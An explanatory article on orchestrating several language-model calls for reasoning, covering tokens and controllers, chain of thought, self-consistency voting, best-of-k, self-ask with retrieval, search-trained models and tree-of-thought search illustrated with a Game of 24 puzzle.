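# Orchestrating several model calls to reason: self-ask, tree-of-thought search and what they cost

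## Model calls, chains of thought and repeated sampling

Multi-call prompting means answering one question with several coordinated requests to a language model. A program might request ten independent attempts and compare them, or break the question into smaller ones and feed each answer into the next request. Researchers proposed the best-known schemes in 2022 and 2023, when models usually replied in one short pass and often failed on problems with several steps. Self-ask has the model generate and answer follow-up questions before it answers the original one. Tree-of-thought search has it propose partial solutions, score them and drop the weak ones. Extra requests cost money and often take more time, and each can introduce an error, so coordinating calls is worthwhile only when it improves the results enough to justify these drawbacks.

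### Calls, tokens and the controller

A model call, or invocation, is one request to a language model, in which a program sends a prompt and the model returns a completion. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, begins with a nearly minimal call, where the prompt is "Hello, Claude" and the completion is "Hello!". The response also includes a count of the tokens used, 12 for input and 6 for output.

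A model processes text in tokens, each of which can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* suggests about four characters per token, or roughly 75 words per 100 tokens, while Anthropic's *Glossary* gives about 3.5 characters per token for Claude. The markers that show who is speaking and where a message ends also count towards a request's total. Providers charge by the token and can set different prices for input and output. Input and output together must fit into the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens that one request can use.

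The model keeps no record of one call when it handles the next. OpenAI describes each text request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic tells developers to send the full conversation history every time. A chatbot appears to remember what a user wrote earlier because the program around it resends the earlier messages with each new one. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a greeting alone takes 12 input tokens, while a request containing the greeting, the reply and a new question takes 30. Both companies now offer to store the conversation on their own servers, which saves the developer some work, but OpenAI still bills the earlier tokens as input on every call.

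Anthropic points out that a developer can write the model's earlier "replies" by hand, so the history re-sent with each call may not be genuine. A call's only information about earlier work is therefore the text that a program put in the prompt.

That program is the controller, ordinary code that decides which call to make next and what text each call receives. *Large Language Model Programs* (Schlag, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2023) gave an early general account of the idea. A conventional program, written in Python for instance, extracts the result from one completion, uses loops and conditions to choose the next step, and assembles the next prompt. The program holds the state of the work, and each prompt contains only what its own step requires. Schlag and colleagues limit prompts this way because instructions and examples for different steps can interfere with each other and take up room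 in the context window, and because a developer can then test each step in isolation. The drawbacks are that somebody has to know a suitable procedure beforehand and that the model loses some flexibility by following it. The current word for such code is "harness". *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, which builds prompts, processes answers, calls external tools and manages state.

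### Chain of thought

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer, within one completion. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, elicited this reasoning by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, the steps and the answer. The model then answers a new question in the same way. In their illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model replies 27 when the examples in the prompt give only the answers, but when they include the steps, it writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9.

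The usual explanation for the difference is that writing out steps gives the model more computation. A model generates text token by token and does a bounded amount of computation for each one, so an answer without steps gets very little. Written steps spread the work over many tokens, and the model can use each intermediate result once it has written it, so a problem with more steps gets more computation. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that intermediate tokens expand the range of problems a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve. (The transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models.) Wei and colleagues left open whether the written steps faithfully describe the computation behind the answer.

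A chain of thought follows a single path. Each step depends on the ones before it, so a wrong first step spoils the rest unless the model detects the error and backtracks. Early prompted models seldom had a way to do this.

### Self-consistency: sampling and voting

One simple remedy is to send the same prompt again. At each position the model scores every possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. The temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. In the notation of *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of generation methods, a token with score s gets a probability proportional to exp(s/τ). As τ approaches 0, the most likely token is always drawn, and as τ grows, all tokens become equally likely. Sending the prompt ten times at a moderate temperature yields ten different chains of thought and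 perhaps four or five different answers.

Self-consistency turns those answers into one by a vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the procedure. The controller sends the same chain-of-thought prompt k times, extracts the final answer aᵢ from each completion, ignores the reasoning, and returns the most frequent answer:

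â = the answer a that maximises #{i : aᵢ = a}, for i = 1, …, k.

Wang and colleagues illustrate repeated sampling with a word problem about selling eggs. Two of three sampled chains reach $18 in different wordings, the third contains a mistake and reaches a different answer, and the vote returns $18. They hypothesize that correct chains tend to reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while faulty chains reach many different answers.

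What is commonly called "majority vote" selects the answer with the most votes, even if that is less than half, as *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) makes explicit. An answer with three votes out of ten wins if no other answer has more than two. Voting can therefore give the right answer to a question the model usually gets wrong, provided its wrong answers differ from one another. Two samples are no better than one, because they either agree or tie, and a tie is broken at random.

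Voting can also entrench an error. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. A handful of samples may favour the right answer by luck, but as the number of samples grows, the wrong one becomes almost certain to win. Bay and Yearick (2026) conclude more generally in *When More Sampling Hurts* that voting converges on the model's most common answer, so its accuracy over a problem set approaches the share of problems for which that answer is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists steady improvement with more samples as a property of self-consistency, but this holds for a question only if the correct answer is also the most common.

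Voting also requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It doesn't work directly on essays, because two essays will almost never be identical. Some later variants instead give all the candidates to one more model call, which picks the most consistent. When answers can be matched, self-consistency needs no checker, second model or knowledge of the right answer, so it is the natural baseline for more elaborate methods.

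### Best-of-k and the perfect checker

Best-of-k, which most papers write as best-of-N, also draws k samples, but instead of taking a vote, the controller returns the candidate that a scoring function rates highest. The scorer might be a suite of software tests, a program that verifies formal proofs, a model trained to predict correctness, or another call that asks a model for a grade. The scorer's ability to recognise a correct answer limits how well the method works.

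With a perfect scorer, best-of-k succeeds whenever at least one of the k samples is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For p = 0.2 and k = 10, this comes to 89 per cent. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems with at least one correct sample. The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using an average p overstates coverage. If a model solves half the problems on a test with probability 0.4 per sample and never solves the other half, the average is again 0.2, but ten samples cover only about 50 per cent of the problems. Bay and Yearick prove that coverage is always lower than the formula gives for the average p when some problems are harder than others.

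Coverage measures how often at least one of the samples is correct. It is not comparable with the accuracy of a method that must choose its own answer, which is a harder task. For example, a program that guesses at random on multiple-choice questions with four options gets 25 per cent right if it must commit to one answer, and voting among its guesses does not improve that. With 20 guesses per question, it "solves" 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7 per cent, of them, but only because the answer key picks out the correct guesses. In *Large Language Monkeys*, a study of repeated sampling on a very large scale, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) treat coverage as an upper bound on success and separate it from what they call precision, the ability to pick the correct samples out of the collection.

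For some tasks, the user has a checker. A proof assistant, which verifies formal proofs mechanically, can reject a faulty proof without knowing a correct one, so coverage equals the share of problems solved. Software tests are nearly as reliable, although a wrong program can pass a finite set of them. Some puzzles can also be checked, such as the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four given numbers by arithmetic to make 24. A few lines of code can confirm whether a proposed equation does so. A fair comparison on such a task lets every method use the checker, because if only one method has it, the comparison mostly measures the checker's value.

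### Parallel calls, chains and trees

The voting and scoring methods above generate each sample independently. Other methods let calls build on one another, and *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* and the survey by Yang and colleagues both classify them by how the calls do so. Three such arrangements are relevant here.

*Independent samples* can run in parallel because no prompt contains anything from another completion. The controller sends the egg problem five times and combines the answers only in the final vote, so the user waits about as long as the slowest call takes. Self-consistency and best-of-k both have this structure.

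In a *chain*, each prompt after the first contains the output of the previous call. Schlag and colleagues discuss whether sunlight can reach the deepest part of the Black Sea. A controller could first prompt the model for the sea's depth and receive "about 2,000 metres", then put that figure into a second prompt asking whether sunlight reaches that far down. Sunlight penetrates only about 1,000 metres of water, so the answer is no. The second call cannot start until the first has finished, and if the first had returned 200 metres, the second would probably have returned yes. Self-ask is a chain of calls, which differs from a chain of thought because a chain of thought sits inside one completion.

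A *tree* search generates several possible next steps, scores them and discards the weak ones. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses the Game of 24 with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. One call proposes several first moves, among them 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, and perhaps 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. Further calls judge how likely each set of remaining numbers is to reach 24. No arithmetic on 10, 13 and 13 makes 24, so a correct judgement lets the controller discard that branch. The next proposal from 4, 4 and 10 might be 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24 completes the solution. Calls on different branches can run in parallel, but each level of the tree has to wait for the scores of the level above. The scores usually come from a language model too, and a wrong score can remove the only branch that leads to a solution.

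Yao and colleagues observe that the simpler methods are special cases of tree search. A tree that never branches is a single chain of thought, and one that branches only at the root and is never pruned is a set of independent samples, as in self-consistency. Unlike self-consistency, tree search can abandon a poor start before generating the rest of the attempt, but it needs extra model calls to propose and score steps.

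### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models trained, mainly by rewarding correct final answers, to write a long chain of thought before they reply. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) and *Think Less, Locally* (2026) say this chain can include hypotheses, checks, backtracking and alternative approaches, all within a single call. OpenAI bills the hidden reasoning as output tokens, so one short visible answer may cost as much as several ordinary calls. A controller that coordinates calls therefore now competes with a model that may try and drop several approaches before returning its first completion.

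## Self-ask: answering a question through follow-up questions

Answering some questions requires answering another one first. To say when the author of *Frankenstein* was born, you have to know that Mary Shelley wrote the book and that she was born in 1797. Researchers call this a two-hop question because it takes two lookups, or hops. Mary Shelley is the bridge entity, which connects the hops but does not appear in the question. Language models often fail on such questions even when they can answer both parts separately. Ofir Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap in 2022 and proposed self-ask to narrow it.

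### The compositionality gap

The gap is a conditional fraction. Of the questions for which a model answers both component questions correctly, it is the share for which the model still gets the whole question wrong:

gap = (both hops right, whole question wrong) ÷ (both hops right).

The following table gives invented results for one model on eight questions.

| Two-hop question | First hop | Second hop | Whole question |
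|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of the country where Angkor Wat stands? | right | right | right |
| When was the author of *Frankenstein* born? | right | right | wrong |
| What is the currency of the country where Machu Picchu stands? | right | right | right |
| When was the director of *Jaws* born? | right | right | wrong |
| In which town was the composer of *The Planets* born? | right | right | right |
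| When was the author of *Dracula* born? | right | wrong | wrong |
| What is the capital of the country where Petra lies? | wrong | right | right |
| Where was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born? | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The model gets both facts right in the first five rows but answers two of those questions wrong, so its gap is 2 ÷ 5, or 40 per cent. Its overall error rate is higher, at 4 out of 8, or 50 per cent, because it includes the *Dracula* and opera-house questions, where the model lacked a fact it needed. Dividing the two failures by all eight questions would give 25 per cent, but that figure would be lower for a model that got fewer facts right, even if it combined them no better.

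In the Petra row, the model answers the whole question correctly without knowing which country Petra is in. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give an example of how this can happen. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model may answer "United States" only because its training text often mentions the actress and the country together. So they leave out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. Without such a filter, shortcuts can make the gap look smaller than it is.

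### Retests on newer models

In most measurements of the gap, the model must answer without writing intermediate steps. Researchers call this latent reasoning because the model can combine facts only inside its network.

Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) repeated the measurement on newer models. Each prompt gave ten examples of a task and then a new input. One task paired book titles with their authors' birth years. Others paired English words with the Spanish for their opposites, or numbers with the result of adding 100 and doubling. Across four such tasks, the gap fell from 72 per cent in the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to 39 per cent in the largest, with 405 billion. In OLMo 2, another openly available family, it fell from 74 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 49 per cent at 32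 billion. The benefit of size levelled off, with no improvement in Llama 3 between 70 and 405 billion parameters.

Reasoning models had smaller gaps: 18 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini, against 49 for GPT-4o, and 31 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, against 41 for DeepSeek-V3. However, Khandelwal and Pavlick let both reasoning models write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning, so these figures measure the gap that remains when a model can write out steps, not how well it combines facts without them.

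Latent reasoning has since improved. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions they could hardly have memorised, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) GPT-4 answered 9.7 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 31 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro 60 per cent. On three-hop questions the figures were 3.9, 7 and 34 per cent, and on four-hop questions every model was at or near chance. These figures count all wrong answers as failures, including those caused by a missing fact.

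The two higher scores depended on filler. After each question, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300, which carry no information but give the model more tokens to compute over. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt suppressed it by writing the start of the reply in advance and marking any reply that contained reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt still sees a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without showing it.

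Smaller models still struggle, even when the prompt contains all the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, with a prompt of seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three stated that one person was born in the same year as another, and the last asked for a birth year. No model reliably beat random guessing, which gets a third of the answers right. The largest transformers reached about 50 per cent, but lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

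### Why knowing both facts is not enough

One explanation is that a model can combine facts without writing out the steps only if its training prepared it to. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models combined two invented facts accurately when they wrote out a chain of thought, but could not do so without one. Even without one, they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew.

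Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, went further by controlling all of their models' training data. They invented 100,000 people, gave each a biography, a friend and an enemy, and trained small models from scratch. The models correctly answered 97 per cent of one-hop questions, such as when a person was born, but only about 1 per cent of two-hop questions, such as when that person's friend was born.

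Karmim and colleagues then added two-hop statements about some of the people to the training text. Accuracy on new two-hop questions about those people rose to as much as 76 per cent. For people who appeared only in plain biographies, it stayed at 1 or 2 per cent, whichever of nine mixtures of added text they used. Added statements that named the bridge person had almost no effect on their own, while statements that left that person out, as the test questions do, raised accuracy to between 54 and 71 per cent. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method for combining facts.

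The experiment's results depended on whether a person had appeared in any two-hop context, not on whether the model had seen the exact combination. Ordinary web text probably supplies many such contexts for famous people and chemical elements, so this finding may be compatible with Greenblatt's results, even though nobody is likely to have written about Tesla's age at death as an atomic number. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that naturally occur together can have the same effect as their added statements.

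*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause inside the network. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts and on two-hop questions built from 95 per cent of them. The other 5 per cent appeared in training only as isolated facts. After long training, the model could use one of these isolated facts as the first hop of a new question, but never as the second.

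Their explanation is that different layers learn different jobs. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity and the upper layers must look up the second fact. In a one-hop question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output, so training on an isolated fact never teaches the upper layers to look that fact up.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the model's input through the same four layers twice, so that the second pass could reuse the lookup abilities of the first. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97 per cent when only the second hop was an isolated fact, and to 84 per cent when both hops were. With natural-language facts and two model designs, it reached between 62 and 79 per cent. These were small models trained for the experiment, so the explanation may not fully apply to commercial models.

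Self-ask makes the model write down the bridge entity, which should help for much the same reason if the explanation is right. The written name re-enters the network at the bottom layer like any other input, and the second hop becomes an ordinary one-hop question.

### The self-ask loop

A self-ask prompt contains a few worked examples in a fixed format, which the model then continues for a new question. Li, Yan and Käfer (2026), in *RASER*, use the example of who the spouse of *Young Man Luther*'s author is. Self-ask would handle it as follows:

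1. *Decision.* The model writes whether it needs a follow-up question. Here it does, because the question does not name the author.
2. *Follow-up question.* The model writes one simpler question, asking who wrote *Young Man Luther*.
3. *Intermediate answer.* The answer, Erik Erikson, goes into the text below the question.
4. *Loop.* The model now decides whether it needs another follow-up. It asks who Erik Erikson's spouse was, and the answer is Joan Erikson.
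5. *Final answer.* When no follow-up remains, the model answers the original question: Joan Erikson.

The loop depends on the model recognising when it has enough information. *IterCOMP* (Yun and Kim, 2026) tested this on MuSiQue, a collection of questions with two to four hops, by giving models each question with either all or only some of the intermediate answers. GPT-4o recognised incomplete information 97.8 per cent of the time but complete information only 74.0 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on complete information fell from 81.8 per cent with two hops to 67.8 per cent with four. It was therefore more likely to ask an unnecessary question than to stop too early. An unnecessary question takes time and can bring in irrelevant text, so Yun and Kim cap the number of rounds. Stopping too early is worse, because the final answer then lacks a fact it needs.

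When information was missing, 90.6 per cent of GPT-4o's follow-up questions addressed the right topic. This share also fell, from 97.9 per cent for two-hop questions to 87.2 per cent for four-hop questions. GPT-4o judged its own follow-up questions, and a question can match the topic without asking for exactly the right fact. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

### One completion or several calls

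In the simplest version of self-ask, the model writes the follow-up questions, their answers and the final answer in a single call. It answers the follow-up questions from what it learned in training, and the controller only extracts the final answer. This is a chain of thought in a question-and-answer format.

The controller can also stop the completion as soon as the model has written a follow-up question. It then gets the answer from a search engine or from another model call that reads retrieved documents, adds it to the text and sends everything back in a new call. If a search engine supplies the answers directly, a question with f follow-ups takes f + 1 model calls, one to write each follow-up and one to write the final answer. If a separate model call answers each follow-up, the total is 2f + 1. The *Young Man Luther* question thus takes one model call without interruptions, three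 with a search engine and five with separate answering calls, and each call has to wait for the one before it.

When a search supplies the answers, it helps to write the follow-ups one at a time. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost-in-Retrieval Problems in Retrieval Augmented Multi-Hop Question Answering*, studied models that write all the sub-questions in advance. The second sub-question often refers to something still unknown, as in "What was the home city of this author?", where the search query lacks the author's name. On samples from three collections of multi-hop questions, searches for the second sub-question found 18.29 per cent less of the relevant text on average than searches for the first. Zhu and colleagues fix this by rewriting each sub-question to include the earlier answers. In the interrupted version of self-ask, the model receives the first answer before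 it writes the second question, so it can include the name from the start.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the final call, which writes the answer, does better with only the sub-questions and their answers or with only the retrieved sentences. The short answers keep the prompt small, but one wrong answer can make the final answer wrong. The sentences avoid that risk but contain more irrelevant text. They gave better results on all three collections with Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and on two of the three with GLM-4-Plus.

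*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) describes a scheme that uses a separate call to combine the answers to sub-questions. The first call answers one sub-question, the second answers another that includes the first answer, and the third answers the original question, given both sub-questions and their answers. The scheme was a response to tests in which models answered both sub-questions correctly but failed the original question in up to 18 per cent of cases.

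### A two-hop question, call by call

Li and colleagues trace a simplified form of self-ask on another question, which asks what year the conqueror who brought down the Achaemenid Empire in 330 BC died. The answer is 323 BC, when Alexander the Great died. They first tried a single search, using the whole question as the query and giving Llama-3.1-8B the ten best-matching passages. The top passages covered the right period but did not name Alexander, and the model replied that it did not know. This attempt used 1,358 tokens.

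Their version of self-ask works as follows:

1. A planning call receives the question and returns two numbered sub-questions. The first asks who ended the empire, and the second asks when "#1" died, where "#1" stands for the first answer.
2. The controller retrieves ten passages for the first sub-question. An answering call sees them with that sub-question and returns "Alexander the Great".
3. The second sub-question is still incomplete, so a rewriting step replaces "#1" with Alexander's name.
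4. The controller retrieves ten passages for the rewritten sub-question. Another answering call returns "323 BC", which becomes the final answer.

Li and colleagues put the total at four calls and about 3,500 to 4,500 tokens. They do not list the calls, but the steps add up to four if the rewriting takes one. Most of the tokens are retrieved text. A passage has up to 128 tokens, so the two answering calls together contain about 2,560 tokens of passages.

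This version differs from the loop described above in two ways. The model plans both sub-questions before it has any answers, and no call receives the original question together with the results. If the model had misinterpreted the question during planning, no later call could have detected the error.

### Related schemes: who plans, and when

Li and colleagues group self-ask with least-to-most prompting and decomposed prompting, because in all three the model writes out the intermediate questions. In least-to-most prompting, one call lists the sub-questions from simplest to hardest, and later calls answer them in order. In decomposed prompting, a planning prompt sends each sub-task to a separate prompt or program designed for it.

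In retrieval interleaved with chain of thought, or IRCoT, the model writes a step of reasoning, and the controller uses that step instead of a sub-question to search for more text. In Li and colleagues' simplified version, each call extracts one short fact from the passages, and the controller adds the fact to the original question and searches again. The controller stops when the model's output indicates that it is done, when a search returns mostly the same passages as before, or after three rounds. On the Achaemenid question, the first round found Alexander's name and the second found 323 BC, for a total of 4,138 tokens.

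| Scheme | When the model plans | What a later call sees |
|---|---|---|
| Self-ask with an interrupting controller | One follow-up at a time, after each answer | The original question and all follow-ups and answers so far |
| Li and colleagues' self-ask | All sub-questions in the first call | One sub-question, with earlier answers filled in, and its passages |
| Least-to-most prompting | All sub-questions in the first call | One sub-question, with the earlier ones and their answers |
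| Decomposed prompting | In a separate planning prompt | For a specialised prompt, only its own sub-task |
| Li and colleagues' IRCoT | No plan; each new fact guides the next search | The original question, the current passages and the facts found so far |

Planning the sub-questions in advance can save time when they do not depend on each other. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval is Cheap, Show Me the Code*, give the example of asking whether Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II is older. A controller that has both sub-questions from the start can look up the two birth dates at the same time, while self-ask would look up one and then the other. For the Achaemenid question, advance planning saves no time, because the second search depends on the first answer.

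Li and colleagues compared their versions on six models and three question sets: MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki) and HotpotQA. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. Self-ask beat a single search with five of the six models on 2Wiki, four on MuSiQue and only one on HotpotQA, where a single search often finds everything needed to answer. IRCoT beat self-ask in 16 of the 18 comparisons, though it often used more tokens. One possible reason for its higher scores is that every IRCoT call still includes the original question. Each comparison used only 200 to 500 questions, so small differences may be noise.

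The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, gained nothing from self-ask. On MuSiQue it scored 48.2 with self-ask and 48.8 with a single search, which used about a third as many tokens. Self-ask raised Llama-3-8B's score from 22.3 to 29.2. Li and colleagues suspected that the larger model was answering partly from memory, so they replaced the correct answer in the retrieved passages with a false one. GPT-OSS-120B still gave the original answer to 38 per cent of the questions, compared with 9 per cent for Llama-3-8B. More searching helps less when a model can already answer from memory, which is a reason to make the extra calls only for questions that need them.

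### Models trained to search while they reason

Since 2025, researchers have also trained models to do what a self-ask prompt demonstrates. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan, 2025) describes the usual loop. The model reasons in writing until it needs a fact, then writes a search query between special markers. The controller extracts the query and adds the retrieved passages to the text, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the model writes an answer.

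This closely resembles self-ask with an interrupting controller, but the model learns the behaviour through reinforcement learning instead of copying it from examples in the prompt. It attempts many questions, and training strengthens whatever led to correct final answers, including when the model searched and how it worded its searches. Search-R1 and ReSearch are two models of this kind. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained ReSearch only on questions from MuSiQue.

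Shi and colleagues report results for prompted and trained methods. The scores below are the percentages of answers that exactly match the reference. All rows except the last use a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Bamboogle is a set of 125 handwritten two-hop questions that a popular search engine could not answer.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 28.9 | 18.9 | 4.7 | 16.0 |
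| Prompted self-ask | 30.2 | 21.5 | 6.8 | 22.1 |
| Search-R1 (trained) | 37.0 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 36.8 |
| ReSearch (trained) | 43.5 | 47.6 | 22.3 | 42.4 |
| Prompted self-ask, 72 billion parameters | 48.2 | 32.5 | 11.8 | 26.1 |

Prompted self-ask scores a few points higher than a single search, and the trained models score much higher. Their lead is smaller on HotpotQA, which Shi and colleagues treat as the training set for the trained methods, than on the other three datasets, so training on HotpotQA is unlikely to explain the whole lead. With a model ten times the size, prompted self-ask beats both trained models on HotpotQA but loses to both on the other three datasets.

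Exact matching exaggerates the difference, because it counts a correct answer as wrong if the wording differs. He and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a 3-billion-parameter model and also used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was correct. On HotpotQA, self-ask scored 14.4 per cent by exact match but 39.0 per cent by GPT-4o's judgement. Search-R1 scored 37.4 and 50.4, so its lead shrank from 23 points to about 11. Training evidently teaches the model, in part, to phrase answers as the test expects. On 2Wiki, though, Search-R1 was still far ahead by GPT-4o's judgement, with 53.4 per cent against 25.0. By the same measure, self-ask scored below a single search on all four collections, so a model this small may not follow the self-ask format well enough to benefit.

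Search-R1 made only 2.2 to 2.8 searches per question on average, about as many as a two-hop question needs. Its advantage therefore probably comes from better queries and better use of the results, not from many searches.

Later work also favours training over prompting. *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026) used the newer Qwen3-4B model and reports averages over seven question sets of 0.29 to 0.34 for prompted IRCoT and 0.46 to 0.47 for the trained Search-R1. *WebSeer* (2025) reports 81.6 per cent on Bamboogle for a trained model that can reconsider its own work. That is far above the Bamboogle scores in the table, but the models and search tools differ, so the gap cannot be attributed to training alone.

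Training does not remove the problem of combining facts. He et al. trained a 3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and examined its mistakes. In 114 of 239 wrong answers on 2Wiki, and 127 of 407 on MuSiQue, the model had gathered enough information to answer correctly. In one case it found the birth years of two film directors, 1936 and 1923, and concluded that the one born in 1936 was born first.

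Commercial assistants now decide when to search the web, much as a self-ask model decides whether it needs a follow-up question, but their thresholds for searching differ widely. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared assistants on the same 1,000 prompts and found that GPT searched for 14 per cent of them and Claude for 83 per cent.

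## Tree-of-thought search: proposing, scoring and pruning partial solutions

A self-ask controller follows a single line of questions, so a bad first question affects every later call. Tree-of-thought search reduces that risk by keeping several partial solutions at once. Yao and colleagues published the best-known version in May 2023 and tested it mainly on GPT-4. They took the idea from Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who from the 1950s on described problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions.

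### Four design choices

Each point in the tree is a state, written as

s = [x, z₁, …, zᵢ],

where x is the problem and z₁ to zᵢ are the thoughts so far. The search begins with x alone, and each new thought makes a longer state. In the Game of 24, x might be the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, and z₁ might be "13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4, 4, 10)". To apply the method to a new task, a developer has to choose the size of a thought, a proposer, an evaluator and a search rule.

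A thought should be small enough for the model to write several good alternatives and large enough for an evaluator to judge. A model can't usually write a whole book coherently in one step, and an evaluator can tell almost nothing from a single token about whether a solution will work. For each thought, Yao and colleagues used one equation in the Game of 24, one word in crosswords and one short plan in a writing task.

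The proposer generates k candidates for the next thought. It can send the same prompt k times and take one thought from each completion. This works well for paragraphs, because two samples will rarely be alike. Short thoughts would often repeat, so a single call lists several candidates instead, which lets the model avoid options already on the list. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, warns that one list may contain less real variety than independent samples, because chat models tend to fall back on a few likely ideas.

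The evaluator estimates how promising a state is. It can score each state separately, with a prompt that asks for a number from 1 to 10 or a label such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The completion may include a step of lookahead (5, 5 and 14 add up to 24) or a commonsense judgement (1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach 24). Alternatively, one call can compare all the candidate states and vote for the best. This suits qualities that are hard to score in isolation, such as the coherence of a passage. The controller can repeat either kind of call and combine the results to even out random errors.

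Earlier search programs needed a handwritten scoring rule, as in the chess computer Deep Blue, or a model trained to score positions, as in the Go program AlphaGo. Prompting a language model for scores is much easier to set up, but the scores may be inaccurate.

### Breadth-first and depth-first search

The search rule decides which state to extend next. Breadth-first search extends all the surviving states by one thought at a time. With a beam width of b and a limit of T thoughts, it works as follows:

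1. The controller starts with one state, the problem itself.
2. For every state it holds, the proposer generates up to k next thoughts. This makes up to b × k new states.
3. The evaluator scores all the new states.
4. The controller keeps the b states with the highest scores and discards the rest.
5. The controller repeats steps 2 to 4 until the states contain T thoughts.
6. A final call writes the answer from the highest-scoring state.

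Sharon classifies this procedure as beam search because a textbook breadth-first search discards no states. Keeping only b states prevents the tree from growing exponentially with depth. However, the search cannot return to a discarded state, even if none of the states it kept leads to a solution.

Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it can before trying another:

1. If the current state is complete, the controller records its answer and returns to the parent state.
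2. Otherwise, the proposer generates up to k next thoughts, and the controller sorts them with the most promising first.
3. The evaluator scores the state that the first thought leads to. If the score is no higher than a set threshold, the controller prunes that state and everything that could have followed from it.
4. If the score is above the threshold, the controller moves to the new state and starts again at step 1.
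5. When a branch ends, the controller backtracks to the parent state and tries the next thought on its list.

Neither procedure guarantees that the answer is right. Sharon therefore separates the goal test, which checks whether a finished solution is correct, from the evaluator, which estimates whether an unfinished one is worth continuing. In the Game of 24 the goal test can be ordinary code, but in a writing task it may have to be another model call.

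### A Game of 24 puzzle from start to finish

Every Game of 24 solution takes three equations, because each one replaces two numbers with their result. At each state, the controller extracts the remaining numbers and prompts the proposer for possible next equations. For the starting numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the proposer might list the six equations below. Yao and colleagues sampled three labels for each new state. This example uses invented labels and counts "sure" as 2 points, "maybe" as 1 and "impossible" as 0.

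| First equation | Numbers left | Can they make 24? | Three labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | yes | sure, sure, sure | 6 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | yes | sure, maybe, sure | 5 |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | no | maybe, maybe, maybe | 3 |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | yes | maybe, maybe, impossible | 2 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | no | maybe, impossible, impossible | 1 |
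| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | no | impossible, impossible, maybe | 1 |

With a beam width of 3, the controller keeps the first three states. One of them (5, 10 and 13) is a dead end that survives because it isn't obviously wrong. The controller also discards 4, 13 and 19, although (19 − 13) × 4 = 24. Neither mistake matters here, since two good states remain. With a beam width of 1, the search would depend only on the top-scoring state.

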